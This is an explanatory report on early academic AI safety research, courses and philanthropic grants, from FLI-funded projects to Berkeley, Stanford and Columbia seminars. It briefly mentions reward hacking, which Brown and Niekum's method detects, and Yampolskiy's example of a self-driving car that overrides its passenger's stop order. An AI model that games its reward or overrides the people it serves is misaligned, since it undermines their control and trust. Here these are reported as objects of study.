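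| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State, machine learning | Situations nobody anticipated | A guaranteed detection rate for unfamiliar inputs (2018) |
| Brian Ziebart | Illinois Chicago, machine learning | Overconfident predictions | Predictions that grow vaguer far from the training data (2016) |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon, Logical Systems Lab | Proofs about machines that move | Learning restricted to provably safe actions (2018) |
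| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon, mobile robots | Explaining a robot's actions | A robot that describes its route in more or less detail (2016) |
| Max Tegmark | MIT, physics | Making learned knowledge understandable | A program that recovered 100 physics formulas from data (2020) |
| Bart Selman | Cornell, automated reasoning | Limits on superhuman machines | A solver for previously unsolved planning puzzles (2020) |
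| Roman Yampolskiy | Louisville, Cyber Security Lab | Whether people can control advanced AI | A classification of routes to dangerous AI (2016) |

### Situations nobody anticipated

Dietterich's 2015 project was about "unknown unknowns", things that a system's designers had not anticipated. In the summary published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposed that a system should detect them, become cautious and ask people for help. It would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the best of the rest.

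A detector can score how strange each input is, but the designer still has to choose a cutoff. For example, the designers of a program that identifies insects in stream water won't have photographed every species it will be used on. They need a way to work out what share of the missing species a cutoff would catch without having photographs of them.

Si Liu, Dietterich, Alan Fern and colleagues found a way in "Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees" (2018). It requires one collection of purely familiar examples and another, unlabeled collection that includes some unfamiliar ones. Suppose 10 percent of the mixed collection is unfamiliar. At some cutoff, the detector flags 5 percent of the familiar collection and 14 percent of the mixed one. If *x* is the share of unfamiliar examples it flags, then

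0.14 = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × *x*

so *x* is 0.95. The cutoff catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar examples, although nobody has identified a single one. The designer doesn't need the exact share of unfamiliar examples, because an upper limit still gives a valid, more cautious cutoff. But the guarantee needs a lot of data when unfamiliar examples are rare, and it covers only the kinds of surprise that were in the mixed collection. A wholly new kind could still get past it.

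Ziebart worked on how systems make predictions. He observed in his proposal that "I don't know" is often a safe answer, but that standard methods tend to be most confident where they have the least reason to be. His approach was to train the system against the worst possible data that still agreed with everything it had seen. One paper listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* applies this idea to predicting numbers. Where training examples are scarce, the prediction moves towards a deliberately vague default.

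### Ethics as a calculation

Conitzer and others at Duke, including the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, wanted AI systems to weigh rights, roles, promises and motives as well as consequences. According to the Future of Life Institute's abstract, they planned to find the relevant considerations through moral philosophy and surveys, and to learn from people's judgments how much each one matters.

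The team's clearest test concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In "Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values" (2018), Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and history of cancer. They turned the choices into weights for a matching program, which first arranged as many transplants as it could and used the weights only to choose between equally large sets of swaps.

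In simulations, the weights made some kinds of patient do noticeably better and others worse. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as the patients stayed in the same order. This is encouraging for learning values from surveys, because a ranking is much easier to get right than exact numbers. The result probably depends on using the weights only to break ties. If the program could give up a transplant to favor a preferred patient, the size of each weight would matter a good deal.

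Halpern defined moral terms instead of collecting judgments. In "Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility" (2018), he and Max Kleiman-Weiner compared what someone did with what they could have done:

blame = (P(harm | action) − P(harm | alternative)) × (N − extra cost of alternative) / N

The probabilities are those the person or machine assigned at the time. The larger N is, the less cost can excuse an action. If there were several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest value that any of them gives. Suppose a self-driving car estimates a 10 percent risk of a collision if it keeps its speed past a school and a 2 percent risk if it slows down. If slowing down has a cost of 20 and N is 100, the car's degree of blame for keeping its speed is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064, whether or not it hits anyone. The definition makes disagreements precise, but people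 still have to agree on the costs and on N.

### Machines among people and other machines

Stone studied "ad hoc teamwork", in which teammates have to cooperate without having agreed on how. In his project for the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, he proposed that human teammates should give a machine negative feedback whenever it did something morally bad, until it developed an "inner-conscience". "A Penny for Your Thoughts" (2020), by Reuth Mirsky, Stone and colleagues, is about a robot that has to fetch tools for a worker without knowing which job the worker has in mind. Asking takes time, and the worker's movements may soon reveal the job anyway. The researchers had the robot compare the time a question would take with the wasted steps it would probably save.

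Tenenbaum's project started from the observation that people coordinate with strangers quite easily. In "Too Many Cooks" (2020), Sarah Wu, Rose Wang, Tenenbaum and colleagues built simulated cooks that watched each other's movements, worked out which subtask each had probably taken on, and chose their own subtasks to fit. The cooks also worked well with unfamiliar kinds of partner, and their guesses about others' intentions resembled those of human observers. CHAI's cooks had needed a model trained on human play to cooperate with people, so this approach was a promising alternative, though the simulated kitchens were tiny.

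Ermon's 2018 project extended inverse reinforcement learning to several players. This is harder because each player's best action depends on what the others do, so the same behavior can come from very different goals. In "Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2019), Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Ermon recovered rewards that correlated strongly with the true ones in simulated games. Ermon's 2015 project was about calculating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy, and one paper from it improved a method for counting the solutions to logic problems. Such work could eventually support safer planning, but it is hard to tell from the paper whether a concern for safety changed the research.

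Wellman studied financial markets, where autonomous programs already competed for money. He proposed to look for ways trading algorithms could destabilize these markets, and to use the results to design better rules. In "Spoofing the Limit Order Book" (2017), he and Xintong Wang simulated traders who learn from the list of outstanding orders, and a manipulator who places orders it doesn't intend to fill. The manipulator could push the price in the direction it wanted. Some traders responded by ignoring the list, but in most of the simulated markets, learning from it remained profitable enough that others continued, so those markets were still open to manipulation. This is an example of the general problem Critch and Krueger described, in which each program serves its owner but the system as a whole does harm.

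### Proofs and explanations

Platzer had built KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of cars, aircraft and other machines whose software controls physical motion. AI systems that learn are difficult to verify this way because they change their behavior after the proof is complete. Nathan Fulton and Platzer dealt with this in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods" (2018) by proving which actions are safe in each situation and letting the system choose only from those as it learns.

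Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and chooses an action once a second. An obstacle is 65 meters ahead. If the car coasts for a second, it covers 20 meters and then needs 40 to stop, a total of 60, so the monitor allows coasting. If it accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, it covers 21 meters and then needs 48.4, a total of 69.4, so the monitor forbids accelerating. The car can experiment freely with any action the monitor allows. But the proof assumes that the brakes and the obstacle behave as the model predicts, so the system also checks its observations against the model. When they disagree, it no longer has a guarantee, and it stops pursuing its task and tries to get back to conditions that the model covers.

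Alex Aiken led a related Stanford project that proposed writing AI software together with a proof that it implements the intended mathematics. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used this approach to build a program for training neural networks, and proved that its calculations contained no systematic error. Such a proof rules out bugs in the training program but doesn't cover what the network learns.

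Veloso and Tegmark wanted people to be able to understand AI systems. Veloso's robots, which escorted visitors around a university building, could describe a trip in a sentence or in minute detail, depending on what the listener asked for. Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu wrote AI Feynman (2020), a program that trains a neural network on data and uses it to look for patterns that simplify the search for an exact formula. It recovered all 100 of the formulas they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. Their paper is about physics, but the hope for safety is that people could extract what a network has learned and check it, though this is much easier for a law of motion than for what a chatbot has learned about helpfulness.

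### Limits on superhuman machines

Selman asked in 2015 how far machines could exceed human intelligence. He proposed to predict which superhuman abilities were feasible using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the computation they require grows as the problems get larger. In his summary, he claimed a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, but many of them would have disputed this.

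Later work by Selman's group suggests that complexity offers only weak reassurance, because a machine can solve the cases that matter even when a problem is intractable in the worst case. There is no known method that always solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, quickly. In 2020 Dieqiao Feng, Carla Gomes and Selman trained a program on easier versions of hard Sokoban puzzles, and within a day it solved some of the hard puzzles that no other solver had solved.

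Yampolskiy was more pessimistic than anyone else in the table. His "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI" (2016) sorts the ways AI can become dangerous by cause (deliberate design, mistakes, the environment or the system's own development) and by whether the danger arises before or after release. He also co-wrote "Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures", one source of the long-term definition of AI safety.

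In "On Controllability of AI" (2020), he argued that people will not be able to fully control advanced AI. In one of his examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the highway. A more sensible car waits for a safe place, one that guesses the passenger's purpose drives to a rest stop, and one that takes over completely goes to the gym because the passenger needs exercise. Each car is meant to be more helpful than the last, but gives the passenger less control. The example shows a tradeoff, but it doesn't establish that all four cars are unacceptable, since most passengers would be satisfied with the one that waits for a safe place.

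### How badly could a learned behavior do?

A robot that has watched a few demonstrations can usually produce a plausible imitation. Daniel Brown, a doctoral student, and Niekum wanted to know how much worse than the best possible behavior it might be, when nobody has written down what "best" means. They presented a method in "Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2018):

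1. Describe each possible goal by a list of weights on features, such as speed or distance from other cars.
2. Give each goal a probability according to how well it explains the demonstrations, on the assumption that the person mostly chooses good actions but sometimes errs.
3. Draw a large sample of goals according to these probabilities.
4. For each sampled goal R, calculate the loss, which is V\*(R) − V(R). V\*(R) is the value of the best possible behavior under that goal, and V(R) is the value of the robot's behavior.
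5. Sort the losses and report one near the top.

Suppose the robot draws 100 goals. Its planned route loses no points under 90 of them but 20 points under the other 10, perhaps because it crosses a flowerbed that the demonstrator never went near. The average loss is only 2, which might look acceptable. Brown and Niekum would report the second-highest loss, 20, as a limit that covers 95 percent of the plausible goals.

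They use the second-highest loss instead of the fifth- or sixth-highest because a sample can be lucky. The chance that at least two of 100 independent draws fall in the worst 5 percent is about 96 percent, so the second-highest loss is a safe estimate of where that worst 5 percent begins. (The sampling method in step 3 produces draws that are only roughly independent.)

Earlier guarantees for this kind of learning needed several orders of magnitude more demonstrations. A simpler alternative compared how much time the robot and the demonstrator spent in each kind of situation, and assumed the worst about any difference. That can be far too pessimistic. For example, if a driver uses two lanes and has no preference between them, a robot that keeps to the right will look very different but perform just as well. In a simulated grid and driving task, the new limits were tighter and more accurate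 than the alternative's. Brown and Niekum also used them to choose between behaviors and to improve a risky one.

The 95 percent figure holds only if the assumptions are right. If the list of features leaves out flowerbeds, none of the sampled goals will include them, and the robot will report a small loss with high confidence. CHAI's off-switch game has the same weakness. Brown and Niekum's method has a more immediate use, because a designer who sees a large reported loss can provide another demonstration before letting the robot act.

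Calculating the best behavior for every sampled goal is also slow. In 2020 Brown, Niekum and colleagues avoided this step with a version that learned from ranked demonstrations of Atari games. A neural network reduced each screen to a short list of features, so checking a possible goal took only simple arithmetic. The program could draw 100,000 goals in five minutes on a laptop. For each behavior, it estimated a low but plausible score instead of how far the behavior fell short of the best one. The researchers used these estimates to detect reward hacking.

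### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Brown and Niekum's robot learns one task, whereas in "Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2017), Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh considered a machine that does a series of tasks for the same person. The person has lasting preferences that apply to every task, such as not wanting things broken, but never states them. Each task also has its own explicit reward. When the machine does noticeably worse than the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behavior. The researchers studied how many times this would happen.

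Suppose the only unknown is how much the person values an intact vase, somewhere between 0 and 100. Each task offers a known bonus for a shortcut that would break a vase. The robot takes the shortcut if the bonus is more than its current guess, which is always the middle of the remaining range. The true value is 72.

| Bonus | Robot's guess | What the robot does | What the person's correction reveals | Remaining range |
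|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | Takes the shortcut | The vase is worth more than 60 | 60 to 100 |
| 75 | 80 | Goes around | The vase is worth less than 75 | 60 to 75 |
| 70 | 67.5 | Takes the shortcut | The vase is worth more than 70 | 70 to 75 |

The robot's next guess is 72.5, so its next mistake can cause a loss of at most 0.5. Every surprise at least halves the range, and a mistake can cause a loss of more than 1 only while the range is longer than 2. The person will therefore see at most six mistakes that large, even if the robot performs a million tasks and an adversary chooses the bonuses.

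With *d* unknown numbers, the range becomes a region in *d* dimensions. Amin and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and let the machine act on the point at its center. Each surprise rules out one side of a plane through the center, and the machine draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. This is less efficient than halving a line. With ten unknowns, a surprise is only certain to remove about 5 percent of the volume. The number of mistakes that cost more than ε is at most on the order of

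*d*² log(*d*/ε)

and they proved that no method can guarantee fewer than roughly *d* log(1/ε). If the machine can design its own tasks and see what the person would do in every situation, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, because it can narrow down all the unknowns at the same time.

The result explains why watching someone do one job is not enough. A robot that has never had a reason to go near the vase can't learn the vase's worth, however long it watches. The theorem limits the number of surprises but not the harm each one does. People can tolerate six mistakes with vases from a cleaning robot, but they might not be able to tolerate even one mistake from a machine that runs a power station. The theorem also assumes that the person notices every serious mistake and then demonstrates the best behavior, which becomes less likely as the machine's work gets harder to follow.

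Singh also worked on avoiding the first mistake. In 2018, he, Shun Zhang and Edmund Durfee designed a planner that changes only the parts of its surroundings the user has said it may change, and picks the most useful questions to ask about the rest.

### Which efforts lasted

The 2015 grants were too small to start a lab. Open Philanthropy found that many of the three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. It thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others were good enough that it might have funded them itself, though it had low confidence in these judgments and didn't name the projects. Whether the work continued depended mostly on whether the professor already had a group and wanted to keep going.

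Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies game theory for advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it $500,000, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. Niekum now runs a lab for safe and aligned robot learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Brown has his own group at the University of Utah. Tegmark leads an AI safety group at MIT. He, Halpern and Tenenbaum helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024.

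Platzer moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, Singh to Google DeepMind and Veloso to the bank JPMorgan. Ermon co-founded Inception, a company that develops language models. Stone combined his professorship with a senior post at Sony AI. Dietterich is an emeritus professor. Yampolskiy is still at Louisville and expanded his argument into a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

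Some lines of work seem to have ended when the funding did. Selman's plan to predict the limits of superhuman intelligence did not become a research program. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington proposed in 2015 to teach planning programs to recognize harmful side effects, but his later work was mainly about making AI systems understandable to their users.

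## How did seminars, courses and workshops bring in students?

Professors who wanted AI safety to outlast a three-year grant had to interest students in it. Between 2016 and 2020 they offered talks, courses, workshops and internships, and some students organized their own events. What students learned as "AI safety" depended heavily on the university. These efforts brought in some researchers, but most of the evidence concerns people who were already interested in the subject or working in related fields.

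### CS 521 at Stanford

In spring 2018, Dorsa Sadigh ran CS 521, the seminar later associated with the Stanford Center for AI Safety. A guest spoke for up to 90 minutes each Thursday morning. Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018) lists fairness, verification, reward hacking, security, policy and ethics among the topics. Students who wanted credit had to attend six of the eight talks between the opening and closing sessions. One of those eight, by Dawn Song, did not take place, and neither did the closing talk.

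Of the eight speakers who did appear, four worked for companies (Lyft, Google Brain, OpenAI and Toyota), three were at Stanford or Berkeley, and one was a justice of the California Supreme Court. Self-driving cars came up repeatedly. James Kapinski of Toyota explained how engineers can check a car's learned software by searching simulations for a failure, or by using simulations to learn a candidate proof of safety that a program then tries to confirm. Ken Shotts, a political economist, asked students whether governments, companies or customers should decide how much a car favors its passengers over other people.

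The seminar also covered advanced AI, which the center left out of its early brochure for companies. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, warned that reinforcement learning could make people extremely good at pursuing simple goals, such as profit or user engagement, without helping them work out what they actually want. The judge, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, spoke about the "near impossibility" of regulating AGI development. A regulator would have to detect AGI research and be able to impose credible penalties for breaking the rules.

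The seminar continued with help from a $6,500 grant for speakers' travel in January 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*. The ten talks in Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2022)* still covered self-driving cars, robots and verification, but they now also covered language models. Jacob Steinhardt argued that AI systems sometimes change their behavior abruptly just from getting larger, and that researchers can often study future abilities through careful experiments on current systems.

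A year later, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford countered that an ability may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right, and its accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50 to 90 percent. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 0.1 to 35 percent. The dispute matters for safety because people would have little warning of a dangerous ability that did appear suddenly.

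Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2023)* also includes an introduction to AI safety by Sam Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic. He described a research community that was concerned with future systems of roughly human ability and had at first been largely separate from academic machine learning. The organizers of the 2023 series evidently thought students still needed such an introduction five years after the 2018 seminar.

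### A second seminar on the same campus

Stanford students could hear much more about advanced AI from Stanford Effective Altruism, a campus group that ran its own series, probably in 2019. Effective altruism is a movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The group was interested in "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

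Two of its nine speakers came from OpenAI, and one each from DeepMind, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. The only two from a US university, Steinhardt and Rohin Shah, were both at Berkeley. Beth Barnes of OpenAI spoke about debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer unaided. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI covered "embedded agency", the study of machines that are part of the world they reason about, so outside events can change their calculations.

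Talks lasted about half an hour, to leave time for discussion. The "final exam" was a three-hour group exercise in strategy. CS 521 introduced students to a range of problems, while this series was meant to help people do research on one of them.

### Berkeley's courses and seminars

CHAI combined the two approaches by holding two seminars a week, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Guests at the technical seminar included Steinhardt, Aleksander Madry, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Cynthia Rudin of Duke, as well as researchers from OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The center's students therefore met people who worked on robustness and on making models understandable, as well as people who shared Stuart Russell's approach.

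Russell also lists three graduate courses:

- *Human-Compatible AI*, spring 2016, which he taught with Anca Dragan a few months before the center opened.
- *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence*, fall 2018, with Andrew Critch.
- *Foundations for Beneficial AI*, spring 2020, with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv.

The 2020 course was mainly about how a machine should make decisions for many people at once. Philosophers and economists had worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. For example, a machine that serves two people needs a way to compare how much each wants something, and a rule for what to do if one enjoys seeing the other suffer. Buchak's field was the theory of rational choice, including how people respond to suggestions. Berkeley Science Review's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2020)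 explains that this matters for AI because a system that tries to learn people's preferences may end up changing them.

The courses also trained the graduate students who helped run them. These students consistently told the center that designing and teaching the new classes had improved their understanding of the field.

### How other universities taught the subject

Dan Weld organized a reading seminar at the University of Washington in fall 2016. The group met for 50 minutes on Wednesdays, and students led most of the discussions. They read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" less than four months after it appeared. The other readings listed in the University of Washington's *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) include papers on stealing a company's model by sending it questions and on explaining a classifier's predictions. A week after the presidential election, the group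 discussed an article on the media's failures in covering it. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, gave a talk on designing systems that obey laws and values, and the law professor Ryan Calo spoke about a "blind spot" in AI research.

At Columbia in spring 2018, Chad DeChant taught a full course with two classes a week, a short paper, a final project and an exam. Students needed to have already taken an advanced course in AI or a related subject. According to Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018), they should expect far more reading and writing than in most computer science classes.

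DeChant began with *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of machines much more capable than people. The class spent four sessions on it and also read skeptics, including an essay by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen arguing that runaway improvement in AI was not near. DeChant then covered regulation, jobs, fairness, predictive policing, autonomous weapons and whether AI systems could deserve rights. The economist Joseph Stiglitz gave a guest lecture on inequality.

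Only two sessions in Columbia University's published schedule had "AI safety" in their titles. For one, students read "Concrete Problems" and CHAI's first paper on assistance games. For the other, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing lectured on formal methods, and the class read a paper on verified AI that Sadigh co-wrote.

| Class | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, fall 2016 | Weekly readings and two guest talks | Trust in existing systems, and their social effects |
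| Berkeley, 2016, 2018 and 2020 | Graduate courses | Controlling advanced AI and serving human preferences |
| Stanford CS 521, spring 2018 | Weekly guest talks | Reliable cars and robots, security and policy |
| Columbia, spring 2018 | Two classes a week, with papers and an exam | Effects of AI on society, starting with superintelligence |

A student could therefore finish an AI safety class without learning any of the technical methods that a student elsewhere would have considered the whole subject. "Concrete Problems" was one of the few things the classes shared. Washington and Columbia both assigned it, and Christiano, who co-wrote it, spoke at Stanford.

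DeChant's students were better prepared to argue about policy than to prove theorems, which may have suited most of them. But a professor who wanted new technical researchers would probably have found more through a course like Berkeley's.

### Workshops, interns and a newsletter

CHAI's annual workshop brought together professors, graduate students and other researchers who already had a strong interest in reducing existential risk from AI, along with some newcomers. The center chose guests from recommendations by past participants. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. Founders Pledge puts the 2019 figure at 85 and estimates that the in-person workshop cost about $1,000 per attendee. The 2020 workshop took place online because of the pandemic. Without travel or limited seating, it was much easier to invite more people, so the 2020 increase is a poor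 measure of how fast interest was growing.

The workshop also helped professors at other universities find each other. Four University of Toronto professors who attended in 2020 were preparing a proposal for an institute on AI safety and governance that would cost $12 million to $24 million.

The center took about seven interns a year. Some were students, and others had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research. Graduate students helped choose and supervise the interns, and so got practice in running a project.

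The *Alignment Newsletter* reached far more people. Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, started it to summarize new research each week. By September 2020, a team of 12 was producing it in English and Mandarin and had summarized almost 1,500 papers. It had over 1,700 email subscribers, about 18 times the 94 people Leech counted on the Alignment Forum. Most subscribers were probably following the field rather than contributing to it, but newcomers could use the summaries to learn what researchers had already tried.

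### Did these efforts recruit researchers?

CHAI's most direct evidence is that a little over half of the participants in its 2020 workshop reported making significant changes to their work as a result. This is weak evidence of recruitment. Russell doesn't say how many people answered the question or what counted as a significant change. Participants had reason to be generous to their hosts, and most had come because they already cared about the subject. Someone who switched from one alignment project to another could truthfully have answered yes. The result suggests that the workshop influenced what safety researchers worked on, which may have been its main value.

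There is better evidence that the courses brought in students, though it covers only a few people. Russell says the classes helped interest Smitha Milli, Jaime Fisac and Neel Alex in the center's work. The clearest case is Fisac, who took the 2016 course, then attended the center's seminar regularly, and later worked on assistance games and contributed ideas to ARCHES. By 2020, 12 of the 21 papers he had written since July 2016 were directly related to the center's goals, and he was starting as a professor at Princeton. Three students is a notable number for a center that had only about 25 PhD students.

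Of the four successful students Russell profiles in his progress report, only Fisac became interested through a course. Sadigh got to know the center through a research collaboration with Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was already a student of the center's professors, and Shah switched from research on programming languages. The center's graduate students also considered informal contact, such as mentoring each other and talking to other AI researchers in the same building, more important for their training than the seminars and courses.

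Russell reports that more applicants to Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning CHAI, and that a record six new PhD students joined the center in fall 2020. This shows that the center attracted students, but not why. Applicants usually mention the professors they hope to work with, and a student might have read *Human Compatible* or hoped for one of Open Philanthropy's fellowships.

Some recruiting also began outside the university. Students and staff from CHAI advised people interested in AI safety at effective altruism conferences and MIRI workshops. Adam Gleave, one of the center's PhD students, volunteered with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The people they met this way had probably already heard the argument about existential risk and needed help finding a supervisor or project.

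### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

Stanford reached undergraduates much more broadly through a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", taught by Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who directed the program in science, technology and society. The course had about 100 students in its second year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

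The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of this course. It launched on May 15, 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Its founding partners included an international security center, a global health program and the local effective altruism community. The initiative planned to support 10 to 20 student projects with money from Open Philanthropy and started a summer research program for undergraduates.

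AI was only one of the initiative's subjects. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists four reading groups: an introduction to the safety of transformative AI, one on biosecurity, one on existential risk and the social sciences, and one on *The Precipice*, philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. An undergraduate who came because of an interest in pandemics could become interested in AI, or the reverse. The initiative was therefore a good place to discover the field, but it didn't provide the technical training that a CHAI student would get.

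SERI later helped to fill that gap by working with a non-profit, AI Safety Support, on the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS). Participants attend talks and workshops, do independent research with a mentor, and meet other alignment researchers in person. The program had funding for a fourth group by about 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, which reproduces the funder's description. MATS resembles CHAI's internships more than a university course, because participants spend much of their time on research. SERI is still active, and its website lists a conference or symposium for each year from 2023 to 2026.

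### Courses since 2020

Regular courses on alignment remained rare for several years. The teacher of one in winter 2024 believed it was only the fifth at a major university, and that three of the other four were less than six months old. This count, in *About This Course*, is probably too low, since Berkeley alone had offered three related graduate courses by 2020. But each had a different title and subject, so even Berkeley students had no standard class they could expect to take every year. The teacher also complained that many of the basic ideas were still scattered across the internet, in forms that newcomers found hard to absorb or evaluate.

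By 2025 several universities had AI safety courses. Stanford University offered CS 120, an introduction to AI safety with weekly required readings and quizzes, and students could contact Professor Clark Barrett with concerns. The Stanford center's 2026 list also includes classes on law, robot navigation and testing safety-critical systems. At Princeton, Peter Henderson taught an advanced seminar on whether current safeguards are sufficient and how to improve them (Princeton University, *COS 598A*, 2025). *AI Safety & Alignment*, the page for Elad Hazan's Princeton seminar, opens with a question that covers both "existential and social risks." Both professors put "alignment" in their course titles, unlike Sadigh and DeChant in 2018.

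Students now often learn about AI safety before they take a class in it. In fall 2025 Boaz Barak taught a course on the subject at Harvard that also drew students from MIT. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explained why they had enrolled. Jay already helped run Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and hoped the course would give a fuller view of the subject, including important threats Jay might have overlooked.

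## What did philanthropic funders pay for, and why?

A PhD student costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, far more than a seminar. Three sets of private donors paid for much of the university work called AI safety. Elon Musk gave through the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy drew mainly on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, gave partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications and recommends grants to donors.

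### The main grants

The table covers grants to US university groups up to early 2021. The amounts for the 2018 round come from Conn, and Jacob Steinhardt's come from Good Ventures. The amount for the 2021 renewal comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), and Tallinn's come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019).

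| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 37 teams worldwide, many at US universities | About $7 million | Up to 3 years | Keeping AI "robust and beneficial" |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launching the center |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Percy Liang, Stanford | $25,000 | – | Planning a larger proposal |
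| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | AI safety and alignment |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Robots with badly specified objectives |
| About 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramer, Stanford | $100,000 | – | Security of machine learning |
| July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Six researchers at US universities | $1,054,289 | Up to 3 years | AGI safety and strategy |
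| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI, Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 years | Students and postdocs |
| Late 2019 | Jaan Tallinn | Laboratory for Social Minds, Carnegie Mellon | $20,000 | – | General support |
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Students working on robustness and values |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Dorsa Sadigh's seminar, Stanford | $6,500 | – | Speakers' travel |
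| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI, Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | More research and student training |
| About 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| About 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| About 2021 | Open Philanthropy | David Wagner, Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
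| About 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| About 2021 | Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |

Open Philanthropy's grants in the table total about $24.4 million, of which CHAI received $17.7 million. Almost half of the total is CHAI's January 2021 renewal, which it would spend after most of the work described so far had taken place.

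Good Ventures updated the listed size of the renewal in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts the center's total from Open Philanthropy at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. Subtracting the two earlier grants leaves about $11.4 million, so the renewal was probably about $600,000 smaller at first.

### The Future of Life Institute's two rounds

Three totals exist for the institute's 2015 program: $11 million, $7 million and $6.5 million. Musk had pledged $10 million, and the institute planned to award $6 million of it in the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. This brought the first round to almost $7.2 million, which the institute announced as about $7 million. The whole program had $11.2 million, counting Musk's full pledge and Open Philanthropy's contribution,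 which left about $4 million for later.

The Future of Life Institute now lists the first round at $6.5 million, with the same number of recipients. It doesn't explain the difference, but the 2015 list showed recommended amounts, so some final payments may have been smaller.

Applicants asked for about $100 million in total, according to Krakovna's *AI Risk Why and How*, and the round could fund about 7 percent of that. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom's new center at Oxford. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, Stuart Russell received $342,727, roughly twice the average for a research project, to work on machines that learn people's values by observing them. Some of the money for US universities paid for events instead of research. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for workshops on controlling autonomous machines,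 and Moshe Vardi of Rice received $69,000 for a meeting about AI and jobs.

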